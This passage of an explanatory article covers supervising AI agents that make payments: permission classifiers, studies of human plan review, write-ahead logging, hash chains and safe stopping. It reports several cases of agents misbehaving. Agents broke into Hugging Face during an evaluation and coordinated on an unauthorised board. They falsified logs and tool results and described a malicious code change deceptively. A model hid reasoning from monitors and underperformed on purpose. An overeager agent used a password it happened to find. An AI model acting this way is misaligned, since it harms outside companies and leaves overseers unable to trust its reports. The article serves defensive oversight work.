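| 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user allowed, for example by using a password it happened to find. The second pass removes most of the false alarms, but it also makes the gate miss more than twice as many overeager actions.

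If the same rates held for the invoice run, the first pass alone would wrongly block about 21 of the 243 actions, enough to reach the limit of 20 refusals and hand the run back to the manager. With both passes, the check would wrongly block about one. Few companies would leave the first pass running alone, even though it catches more bad actions.

The 17% figure is based on about nine missed actions out of 52, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 actions also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest to catch.

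In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The same problem could arise if the manager told an invoice agent to tidy up a supplier's record. He would know better than any classifier whether he meant to include the account number.

When harmful actions are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can make most refusals wrong. If 0.2% of actions are harmful, the gate stops about 17 of the 20 harmful actions in every 10,000. It also stops about 40 harmless ones, so fewer than a third of its refusals are correct. A person reviewing those refusals will soon learn that most are mistakes and may start overruling the gate by habit. Anthropic's design avoids some of this by sending refusals to the agent first.

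A count of refusals is therefore as poor a measure of automated checks as it is of human reviewers. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May have included a refusal, which Anthropic offers as evidence that the gate is effective. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one wrongful refusal.

Anthropic describes auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who examine every action carefully. It says auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and the August article still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

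### Tests by outside firms

Two outside firms have since tested the gate in work with Anthropic. According to Anthropic, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, and Apollo then retested it on others that Anthropic had never seen. On the unseen attacks, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had caught before. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but the result on the unseen attacks is more convincing because Anthropic had used the others to improve the classifier.

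The 17% from March, the 11% that the classifier missed in the tester study and Apollo's 7% don't form a trend, because they come from different collections of actions. The same gate would score worse on a harder collection.

The other firm, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence for the gate, because Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly all of these attacks without it. With permission checks bypassed, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against them on average.

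In the same test, 19.03% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding agent Codex succeeded when the agent had full access, and 5.83% succeeded when Codex reviewed actions automatically. If nothing else differed between the two settings, automatic review stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, commissioned the comparison, and OpenAI released a newer version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

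### Can people tell a flawed plan from a good one?

A controlled experiment gives little support for the idea that people are better at reviewing plans than single actions, which the 39% rejection rate might suggest. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an assistant built on GPT-3.5 for six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency or booking a flight. The assistant wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the assistant during execution, some could do both and some neither.

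Three of the six plans contained a flaw. He and colleagues asked the participants whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome, and counted the answer as right if they trusted a good plan or distrusted a flawed one. They also rated the quality of the plans from 1 to 5, before and after editing:

| Task | Original plan | Right answers across the four groups | Quality without editing | Average quality with editing |
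|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 11–27% | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 |
| Pay a credit card | Flawed | 11–21% | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 3–10% | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 |
| Set an alarm | Good | 80–97% | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 |
| Book flights | Good | 82–90% | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Good | 75–85% | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 |

The clearest evidence comes from the two groups who couldn't edit the plans, because they all judged the same ones. On average, they distrusted about 13% of the flawed plans and about 13% of the good ones, so their distrust didn't indicate whether a plan was flawed. These are simple averages over only six tasks, but He and colleagues also report a correlation close to zero (0.056) between plan quality and trust across all participants.

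Letting people edit the plan helped in one task but did harm in another. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into a single step, but the software could carry out only one action per step. Editing raised the success rate from zero to 10–13%. But participants also changed plans that were already good, and in the alarm task success fell from 89–95% to 75–82%.

Correcting the assistant during execution was somewhat more useful. In the trip task, the plan was good, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't fit the request. When participants could step in, the success rate rose from 3–6% to 22–23%. This was the only task with a significant improvement, and most trips still went wrong. He et al. conclude that involving people in execution helps more consistently than involving them in planning, though neither improved their judgement of when to trust the result.

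Automation bias is a more likely explanation than fatigue, since no participant judged more than six plans. He and colleagues suggest that the plans looked convincing because they were well structured and covered most of the request. One participant left most of them unchanged because they looked fine. Participants who reported more experience with automated assistants were slightly worse at judging whether the execution had succeeded.

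The study is limited because it used GPT-3.5, which is far behind current models, and crowdworkers who did simulated errands and earned only five pence for a correct result. The flaw in the currency plan was also specific to the software. Someone who knows the work and stands to lose money may do much better. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a plan is sound because someone has reviewed it.

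### Planning together with the agent

Some systems let the user help write the plan as well as approve it. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a web-browsing agent of this kind, built at Microsoft. The user can edit the steps directly or ask for changes in a message, and nothing runs until the user accepts the plan. If the agent needs a new plan partway through, the user has to approve that too. Separate action guards can stop individual steps. Developers mark each type of action as always, sometimes or never irreversible. Actions marked "always" need the user's approval, those marked "never" run without it, and a language model decides whether the rest need it.

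Mozannar and colleagues also describe Cocoa, an earlier system for scientific research in which the user and the agent plan together and can divide the steps between them. Unlike Magentic-UI, Cocoa doesn't let the agent replan after the planning phase.

The Magentic-UI team tested whether a user's help improves results by having a language model play the user on 162 questions that require research and calculation. The agent answered 30.3% correctly alone, 51.9% with a simulated user who had extra information, including a solution plan written by a person, and 42.6% with one who had no extra information but ran on a stronger model. The agent asked the better-informed user for help in only 10% of tasks and the other in 4.3%, though the better-informed user also supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, when the agent had none. The test shows that a little of the right information can help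 an agent a lot, but not that a real person without the solution would find the flaw in a plan.

The team also watched 12 people use the system. They often edited plans, usually to add their own preferences, which suggests that the 39% in Claude Code may partly reflect users' preferences too. They wanted approval requests for payments and emails, but half thought that adding an item to a shopping basket didn't need approval. Several wanted a third option besides approving or rejecting an action, so that they could tell the agent what to do instead.

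Being involved in the plan didn't make these people reliable checkers. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), one task was to compare the cost of annual passes and day tickets for a family visiting an aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the correct figure.

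### Checking the result of a run

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tested whether a better display would help people find an agent's errors. Their study was independent of Anthropic and used more realistic mistakes than Anthropic's study did. It doesn't replicate that study, though, because the participants judged finished answers and knew that this was their job.

In the first of these tests, 12 people judged an agent's answers using three kinds of summary. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The ranking is only rough because each kind of summary came with different tasks. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake more likely, because the steps can all be sensible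 even if the agent misread a price in one of them.

The researchers then built a display around the list of requirements and tested it on 12 new people. Each person judged four answers with the new display and four with the old one, and half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy rose from 73% with the old display to 77% with the new one. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the gain came entirely from accepting two more correct answers. With the new display, they found errors faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they missed an error, they were more confident in their wrong judgment, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6.

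These participants caught 54% of errors, far more than the testers' 13.6%, but they spent almost four minutes on each answer, had nothing else to do, and faced an error half the time. A manager approving payments has none of these advantages. The comparison suggests that review may work better as a separate task with time set aside for it than as an interruption to other work, though these participants still missed nearly half of the errors.

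The display showed green ticks beside the requirements, and the researchers suspect that these raised people's confidence. A tick appeared even when the agent had wrongly assessed a requirement as met. This is another reason to base an approval screen on facts the software has fetched itself.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

People may also change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. The share was over 40% among users with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does from when it starts until it next stops.

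Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The data are consistent with that, but Anthropic names other possible causes. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the change may only reflect people setting it up the way they prefer. People who disliked the agent had probably also stopped using it long before their 750th session.

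An interruption doesn't show that a user caught a bad action either. The most common reason, given for 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or correct the agent. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but the study doesn't count how many did, or how often users failed to stop a harmful action they were watching. It also used Claude to classify the reasons.

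Watching an agent and interrupting it when something looks wrong works well for programming, where people can test the result and usually restore an earlier version, but a manager who only watches payments will usually notice a wrong account number too late to stop the payment. Experience with an agent is therefore a poor reason to remove the approval step before an action that can't be undone.

### Measuring a reviewer's miss rate

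None of these studies tested people who approve payments, so a company has to measure its own reviewers. It can plant known bad cases among the real ones, as the vendor did. For the invoice agent, someone in finance could occasionally add a forged invoice to the list, with the harness set to block the payment even if the manager approves it. The share of forged invoices he approves is his miss rate. The company should also count how many genuine payments he refuses, because a manager who refused everything would have a miss rate of zero.

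At one planted forged invoice per weekly run, it takes almost five months to test the manager on 20. If he catches 5 of them, his true catch rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 47%, so you still couldn't tell whether he reaches the 20% needed for a gate on a 20,000-dollar payment. Planting more per run gives an answer sooner, but it makes forgeries more common than they normally are, and a manager who has come to expect one in every run will look harder than he otherwise would.

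An automated gate is much easier to measure, since the company can run it on thousands of past and invented payments in an afternoon. The invented payments should include the mistakes the company's own agent has made, such as paying an invoice twice, because a test set of only obvious fraud would overstate how much the gate catches.

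## What should be logged, and when?

Some forged invoices will get past both the manager and the automated gate, and the company then depends on its action log. It can use the log to watch the agent as it works, reconstruct how a loss happened, and prove who approved a payment.

These uses differ in when the harness has to write. For live monitoring, an entry is useful only if it reaches the monitor before the next commit point. If the harness sends its entries every five minutes, the agent can submit ten payments before the monitor receives the first entry. For reconstruction, people may not read the entries for weeks, but the harness has to write them as events happen, because a program that crashes loses whatever it hadn't yet stored. Proof of approval needs an entry at the moment of the decision, before the action runs. If the harness filled in the details later, it might copy from the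 register an account number that the manager never saw.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) also treats real-time monitoring and activity logs as separate measures. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can build agents to record their own activity automatically, which makes agents easier to trace than human staff in some ways. But agents work too fast, and in too many places at once, for ordinary monitoring methods.

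### Before the action and after it

Before any action with an outside effect, the harness should log what it is about to do and wait until that entry is safely stored. It should then run the action and log the result in a second entry. Databases use a similar method, called write-ahead logging, to recover from crashes.

Suppose the computer running the invoice agent loses power during payment 17. If the harness records only results, the log ends with payment 16, and nobody has a reason to ask the bank about payment 17. If the harness also records each action before the agent attempts it, the log ends with an entry for payment 17 that has no result.

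That entry alone doesn't show whether the money moved. The request may never have left the computer, the bank may have refused it, or the bank may have paid but its reply was lost. The company has to ask the bank, which is easier if the harness put a unique reference in the entry and sent the same reference with the payment. Some payment systems treat two requests with the same reference as one, so the agent can safely repeat the request. With other systems, a person should check first, because a second request could pay the supplier twice.

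| Entries for a payment | What the company can conclude |
|---|---|
| None | The harness didn't send it |
| Intention only | Unknown, so ask the bank |
| Intention, and the bank refused | No money moved |
| Intention, and the bank accepted | The bank took the order, though it may still return the money |
| Result only | The log is incomplete or someone has altered it |

The first row holds only if the harness always stores the intention before acting and the agent has no other way to reach the bank. The harness should also record a timeout as "unknown", because a missing reply doesn't mean the payment failed.

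The 160 actions without outside effects need only one entry each, since the agent can safely repeat them. The other 83 need two each, so the run produces 326 entries, plus those for approvals and plans.

### What each entry should contain

Every entry needs the time and the identity of the agent. The other fields depend on the kind of entry:

| Field | What it lets someone find out |
|---|---|
| Goal | Which request the action served |
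| Plan version | Which plan was in force |
| Reason for replanning | What led the agent to change the plan |
| Action and exact arguments | The tool, supplier, amount and account |
| Result | What the tool or the bank replied |
| Approver and what the screen showed | Who decided, and on what information |
| Model version | Which model chose the action |
| Cause | Which earlier entry, or which other agent, led to this one |

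A company can't replace a missing log entry by running the agent again. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies warn that an agent can act differently even when the prompt looks identical. They also recommend logging changes to an agent's identity and permissions. Those records can explain why a bank tool rejected a request on Monday and accepted the same one on Tuesday.

The harness can observe most of these facts directly, but the reason for replanning is usually the agent's own explanation. The log should label it as the agent's explanation so that nobody mistakes it for an established fact.

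### The entries for invoice 17

The payment for invoice 17, which the manager approved before the agent changed the supplier's account, shows how the fields work together. The log could look like this, leaving out the fields that stay the same throughout:

| No. | Time | Entry | Plan | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00 | Manager approves 2,000 euros to account 4471. Screen showed the purchase order and version 7 of the supplier's record. | 1 | Request to pay 40 invoices |
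| 2 | 10:03 | Manager approves a change of account to 9026 and notes that he phoned the supplier. Screen showed both numbers. | 1 | Request to change bank details |
| 3 | 10:04 | Intention: replace 4471 with 9026 in the register. | 1 | Entry 2 |
| 4 | 10:04 | Result: register changed, record now at version 8. | 1 | Entry 3 |
| 5 | 10:08 | Harness blocks the payment to 9026, because the approval covers account 4471 and version 7. | 1 | Entries 1 and 4 |
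| 6 | 10:08 | Agent replans: pay the other invoices first, then ask again about invoice 17. | 2 | Entry 5 |
| 7 | 10:21 | Manager approves 2,000 euros to account 9026. Screen showed both numbers and version 8. | 2 | Entry 6 |
| 8 | 10:22 | Intention: pay 2,000 euros to 9026, reference 17-B. | 2 | Entry 7 |
| 9 | 10:22 | Result: bank accepts payment 17-B. | 2 | Entry 8 |

An auditor who starts from the payment in entry 9 can follow the last column back to the second approval, the new plan and the change of account. If the log contained only entries 1 and 9, the agent would appear to have paid an account that nobody had approved. If it contained only entries 7 to 9, the payment would look routine, and the auditor wouldn't learn that the account had changed 18 minutes earlier. The harness can't confirm the phone call in entry 2, so the auditor has only the manager's word for it.

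### Comparing the log with the plan

With a fixed plan, a program can check the log against the plan in both directions. A planned payment with no logged result means the agent skipped it or its outcome is unknown, and a logged payment that isn't in the plan could have come from a forger.

With online planning, the log is the only record of how the plan changed. The Perseverance rover reschedules its activities many times under a single list from Earth, so engineers can't tell from the list alone why the rover took a photograph at a particular moment. An agent's harness should store each new plan in full before the agent takes the first action under it. The stored plans take up very little space. If the invoice agent replans five times, the log contains six lists of at most 40 invoices each.

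An auditor can then compare each action with the plan in force at the time. Someone also has to compare each version of the plan with what the manager asked for, because an agent that adds a forger's payment to its plan and then makes the payment has followed its plan exactly. The six agencies recommend comparing an agent's current objectives with the approved ones before it acts, which could catch the extra payment while the company can still stop it.

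A ReAct agent may have no plan to store. The log then contains its actions and whatever reasons it wrote down, and an auditor has to infer the rest.

### What the records of the Hugging Face attack revealed

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions the agents took from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face could reconstruct those actions only because the agents had left logs in an outside workspace.

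Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) followed on 16 July. Automated monitoring had flagged the intrusion, but the company didn't know which model was behind it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI investigated its own agents after a security alert on 19 July. On 20 July it connected them to the attack, and it said so publicly the next day. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the connection came about when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found in its investigation and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

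For four days after the disclosure, one company had a record of the attack but didn't know whose agents had carried it out, while the other had the agents' transcripts but hadn't linked them to the attack. Chan and colleagues propose *agent identifiers*, which would show an outside service that it is dealing with an agent and identify that agent. An agent that is breaking in may not present its identifier, so whoever runs an agent should also keep a searchable record of its requests to outside services.

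One OpenAI team had also noticed similar behaviour in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant it was. Live monitoring also needs someone who reads the entries and can act on them.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much work it takes to reconstruct what many agents did. METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

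The investigators had a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, each from a single agent run. By tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them, they could follow how an idea spread and which agents acted on it. To see how much was missing, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages, although many transcripts had gaps.

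The transcripts had start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI considered it infeasible to recover the missing times in the time available, so METR estimated them and checked its method against exact times for 20 actions. METR also mistook "PHASEONE", a name an agent had given itself, for a stage in a joint project, and only learned otherwise on its third visit to OpenAI.

A company that runs several agents should have the harness give each one its own identity and its own record, with the time of every action. If three invoice agents share one bank login, the bank's statement lists their payments without showing which agent made which. In its advice of 20 August, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also recommended a distinct identity for every agent, according to Infosecurity Magazine. When one agent sends work to another, both records should contain the same message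 number so an investigator can match them.

METR's brief covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, and whether they worked together or concealed anything. The fields above contain most of this information if the harness recorded them at the time.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to falsify their own transcripts because they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read them. METR found deliberately falsified tool results in more than 7% of the transcripts, though all the cases it saw were small and obvious tests. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents changed some logs they could reach, but the transcripts didn't come from those logs. The investigators saw no successful change to the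 transcripts' source but couldn't rule one out.

The six agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete a log until a person has reviewed it. In the invoice run, the harness would send its log to a separate machine that allows entries to be added but not changed.

A *hash chain* makes later changes detectable. Each entry $e_i$ gets a code $h_i$, which a hash function $H$ computes from the entry and the code before it:

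$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i).$$

A very weak hash is enough to illustrate this. Multiply the previous code by three, add the last four digits of the account, and keep the last three digits of the sum. The chain starts from zero, and someone later replaces the account in the second entry with 4471:

| Entry | Original account | Original code | Account after the change | Recomputed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
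| 1 | 3308 | 308 | 3308 | 308 |
| 2 | 9026 | 950 | 4471 | 395 |
| 3 | 5627 | 477 | 5627 | 812 |

For the second entry, $3 \times 308 + 9026 = 9950$, so its code is 950. After the change, the sum is 5395, so the stored code of 950 no longer matches. If the forger corrects it to 395, the third code is also wrong, because it should now be 812.

A forger who can write to the whole log can recompute every code after the change, making the chain consistent again. The company should therefore regularly give the latest code to someone else, such as its auditor. The auditor's code, 477, won't match the forger's, 812. The auditor can also use the saved code to detect whether someone has deleted the last entries, which the chain alone can't reveal.

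In this toy version, replacing 9026 with 8026 still gives the code 950. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a different entry with the same code.

A chain protects an entry only after the harness has written it. If a tool returns a false result, the log will preserve that result. The company should therefore compare the log with a record that the agent can't influence, such as the bank's statement.

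### What recorded reasoning can prove

Many language models write out a *chain of thought*, or step-by-step reasoning, before they act. If the log includes it, investigators can learn things the actions alone wouldn't reveal. METR used chains of thought to find out why agents had joined the attack. The most common reason was to learn how the scorer worked.

An agent's description of its actions can also mislead. One agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description. METR used another model to help analyse the transcripts, and that model's summary didn't make clear that the change was deceptive. The submitted code was better evidence than the description or the summary.

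Reasoning may also reveal less in newer models. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model's *monitorability* was lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI's testers pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks.

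OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. It found no sign of reasoning hidden in unrelated text. But *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the model's system card as reporting that monitorability also fell in OpenAI's standard tests.

Incriminating reasoning can still be strong evidence, but the absence of it now counts for less. Let $p$ be the chance that an agent misbehaved, judged before anyone reads its reasoning, and $m$ the chance that a misbehaving agent's reasoning reveals it. If well-behaved agents never write anything incriminating, the chance of misbehaviour after reading a clean chain of thought is

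$$\frac{p(1-m)}{p(1-m) + (1-p)}.$$

With $p = 1\%$, clean reasoning lowers the chance to about 0.1% if $m$ is 90%, but only to about 0.5% if $m$ is 50%. These values are invented, and a company rarely knows $m$ for its own agent. The company should keep the reasoning if the provider makes it available, but an auditor shouldn't clear a payment just because the reasoning looks clean.

### Volume and privacy

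It's easy to record far more than anyone can read. Suppose each action adds 500 words to the agent's context, and the harness saves the whole context every time. Over 243 actions, it stores

$$500 \times \frac{243 \times 244}{2} \approx 14.8 \text{ million words},$$

of which only 121,500 are new. The six agencies note that agent logs are often repetitive, and recommend storage methods that save space without losing critical information. Here the harness can simply save what each action added.

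METR's transcripts often ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Logging actions in structured fields reduces this problem for routine questions. For example, an ordinary database query can list every payment whose account differs from the approved one, without a model having to interpret the log.

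Detailed logs also gather sensitive data in one place. A copy of what the manager saw includes the supplier's bank details, and a poorly designed harness might save the bank password along with the request. Hugging Face's log of the attack contained credentials. After commercial models refused to process the attack data, the company analysed the log with an openly available model on its own computers, which also kept the credentials in-house.

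Chan and colleagues consider how informative and how intrusive each form of logging is, and discuss the risks to privacy and the power that comes with holding the records. A full copy of every email reveals far more about people than a count of payments does. The harness should remove passwords before it writes an entry, and only people investigating a problem should be able to open the invoices and screens.

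A hash chain makes deletion harder, because removing a name from an old entry changes that entry's hash and breaks the chain. The company can avoid this by storing personal data separately and putting only a hash of it in the log. Someone could still recover an account number from a plain hash by trying every possible number until one matched, so the harness should add a long random value before hashing and store that value with the personal data. When the company deletes both, the chain is still valid, but nobody can recover the account number from the log.

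### The EU's logging duties

The European Union's AI Act includes logging duties for high-risk systems, though these won't apply before December 2027. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires such systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. SpringLex's *Article 12 Record-keeping* (2024) lists three purposes for this logging: identifying when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the organisation using it monitor its operation. These purposes cover monitoring and much of reconstruction, but not proof of who approved an action, so a company that wants such proof shouldn't assume a compliant product will supply it.

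Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial services law requires. Article 26 sets a similar six-month minimum for the organisation using the system, according to the appliedAI Institute.

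Six months can be too short. Finding small, repeated overcharges requires comparing many runs, and the company would have logs for only 26 of the year's 52 weekly runs. The Act's minimum probably doesn't apply to the invoice agent, so the company has to decide for itself how long to keep logs, taking into account how long it can still recover a wrong payment.

### OpenTelemetry's unfinished conventions for agents

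OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that provides a common format for software from different makers to record what it does. Its basic record is a *span*, which describes one operation with a start and an end and can identify the operation that caused it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists five kinds of span, but none for an approval: one is for creating an agent, two are for calling an agent, one is for running a workflow and one is for running a tool.

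The OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions keep changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, describes additions in every release from v1.37 to v1.41, including new rules for tool calls. Earlier versions recorded each message as a separate event, and developers found the many events hard to search. In June 2026, the project moved the conventions to their own repository. By 21 August, they were still marked "Development" and had no official release there (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*).

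A company can still use the conventions for routine monitoring, but should note which version it follows and add its own fields for plan versions and approvals. It also shouldn't rely on spans alone to record payments. The software normally sends a span only when the operation ends, so if the computer loses power during payment 17, the span for that payment may never reach the log. The harness has to log the intention to make each payment as a separate entry before the payment starts.

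## Where can a running agent be stopped, and what does stopping leave behind?

If someone stops the invoice agent in the middle of payment 17, the log shows that the agent intended to pay but not whether the payment went through, as it would after a power cut. The company then has to ask the bank what happened. If someone stops the agent ten seconds earlier, while it is still comparing the invoice with its order, the company has nothing to clear up.

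### Pausing, cancelling and cutting off

When a person *pauses* an agent, the harness starts no new actions but keeps the plan, the approvals and the results, so the agent can continue later. *Cancelling* ends the run for good, though the harness may tidy up first, for example by discarding drafts. Pausing and cancelling work only if the harness still responds and the agent can't act without the harness. *Cutting off* an agent takes away its ability to act, whatever the harness is doing, for example by killing the process or withdrawing the agent's access to the bank.

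| Kind of stop | The action in progress | What remains afterwards | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Finishes | The whole run, ready to continue | Something looks odd |
| Cancel | Finishes, unless the tool can call it off | The completed payments | The goal or the plan is wrong |
| Cut off | May break off halfway | Perhaps unknown results and unsaved work | The agent ignores a pause or acts outside the harness |

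An unnecessary pause wastes only a little time, so a manager who is unsure should pause the agent first and investigate afterwards. The harness can also escalate automatically. If the agent is still acting, say, ten seconds after a pause, software outside the harness can cut it off.

### Safe stopping points

A *safe stopping point* is a state where the agent can stop without leaving a change half-finished. An agent processing an invoice can stop safely between any two actions before it submits the payment. After that, the money has moved but the supplier doesn't know yet, so the agent can't stop safely again until it has sent the confirmation email.

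With a fixed plan, someone can mark these points before the run. The plan checker already works out the state after every action, so it can also test each state against a rule such as "the supplier of every paid invoice has had an email". Of the six states, only the one after submission fails. If a stop signal arrives as the agent starts to submit a payment, the agent therefore has to finish the submission and the email before it stops, which takes ten seconds.

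The rule has to suit the plan. If the agent holds all 40 emails for a single approval at the end, every state between the first payment and that approval fails the rule. The company could use a weaker rule, "an email is waiting for every paid invoice", and make sure the waiting emails survive a stop.

With online planning, nobody knows the steps in advance, so the harness has to look for safe stopping points during the run. It can check the log for an intention without a result, which would reveal an unfinished payment. But this check can miss an unfinished change that takes several actions. Suppose the agent updates a supplier's account by deleting the old register entry and then creating a new one. If it halts after the deletion, every action in the log is complete, so the harness has no way to detect that the supplier is missing from the register.

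The agent could tell the harness that the two actions belong together, and the harness could then delay a pause until both are done. A tool that replaces the account in one action is safer because it doesn't depend on what the agent reports. The EU's requirement that people can stop a high-risk system in a safe state may therefore affect the design of the tools as much as the design of the stop button.

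### Continuing without paying twice

To resume a paused agent, the harness needs a record of the payments already sent, the plan in force and the approvals that are still valid. It should get this information from the log, since the language model's context may no longer contain it.

Restarting a stopped process from the beginning can be worse than leaving it stopped. DZone, a website for software developers, gives the example of a failed billing process that, if restarted, would charge customers again for every month since they opened their accounts. *Fault tolerance and data consistency using distributed sagas* describes how a user who retries a trip booking that failed partway may book everything twice.

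An action is *idempotent* if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a supplier's account to 9026 is idempotent, but sending an email isn't. A payment is idempotent only if the bank ignores a second request with the same reference. When the harness cannot determine whether an action ran, it should repeat the action only if it is idempotent.

The usual checks at submission matter more after a long pause, such as a weekend, because more approvals will have expired. The harness also has to keep the reason for the pause. If the manager stopped the run because he distrusted one supplier, he should block that supplier in the harness's rules before continuing, rather than only mention it to the agent.

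### Sagas and compensating actions

*Sagas* (1987), a database paper by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem, describes a method for handling work that stops halfway. A database transaction is a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. Databases often ensure this by locking the records involved until the transaction finishes. Other transactions that need the same data have to wait, as Reactive Design Patterns' *Saga* explains. The wait is tolerable if the transaction lasts a fraction of a second, but not if it lasts hours.

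Garcia-Molina and Salem split the long transaction into a sequence of short ones, $T_1, \dots, T_n$, which they called a saga. Each takes effect as soon as it finishes, and other work can run in between. According to DevPath's *Long-Lived Transactions and Sagas*, each $T_i$ also has a compensating transaction $C_i$. In an agent's run, $C_i$ is a *compensating action*, which offsets an effect that nobody can erase. The system then guarantees that it will carry out either

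$$T_1, T_2, \dots, T_n$$

or, if it has to give up after step $j$,

$$T_1, \dots, T_j, C_j, \dots, C_1.$$

For a supplier with new bank details, the steps could look like this:

| Step | Action | Compensating action | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Change the account from 4471 to 9026 | Restore 4471 | Payments that others sent to 9026 in the meantime |
| 2 | Pay 2,000 euros | Ask for a refund | The recipient may refuse |
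| 3 | Email the supplier | Send a correction | The supplier has read the first email |

If the manager cancels after step 2, the harness undoes the steps in reverse order, first requesting the refund and then restoring the old account. If it restored the account first and then used the register to look up where to send the refund request, the request would go to the owner of account 4471, although the money went to 9026.

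A saga can also recover by going forward. Garcia-Molina and Salem describe a system that saves its state at certain points, returns to the last saved state after a failure, and completes the remaining steps. This works for a bank outage, while undoing the completed steps is better when the request was wrong from the start. One invoice run may need both. If the manager stops it after 29 payments because one of them was wrong, he wants to reverse that payment and then make the remaining 11. The harness therefore shouldn't automatically start claiming refunds when someone presses stop.

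The guarantee also assumes that every compensating action eventually succeeds. An honest supplier will probably return a mistaken payment, but a forger won't. The agent should therefore leave steps it can't reliably offset until last, so that it hasn't yet taken them if an earlier step fails. Compensating actions such as refund requests and register changes also have outside effects, so they need the same approval as any other action. A person or separate software should carry them out, not the agent that made the mistake.

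### Nine more payments

Suppose the manager has approved all 40 payments at the start and is now only watching. The agent begins to take account numbers from the wrong row of the register and submits a payment every 30 seconds. The manager needs 3 minutes to notice the first wrong payment and 1 minute to decide what to do. The stop signal takes another 30 seconds to have an effect, including the wait for a safe stopping point. In that time, the agent submits

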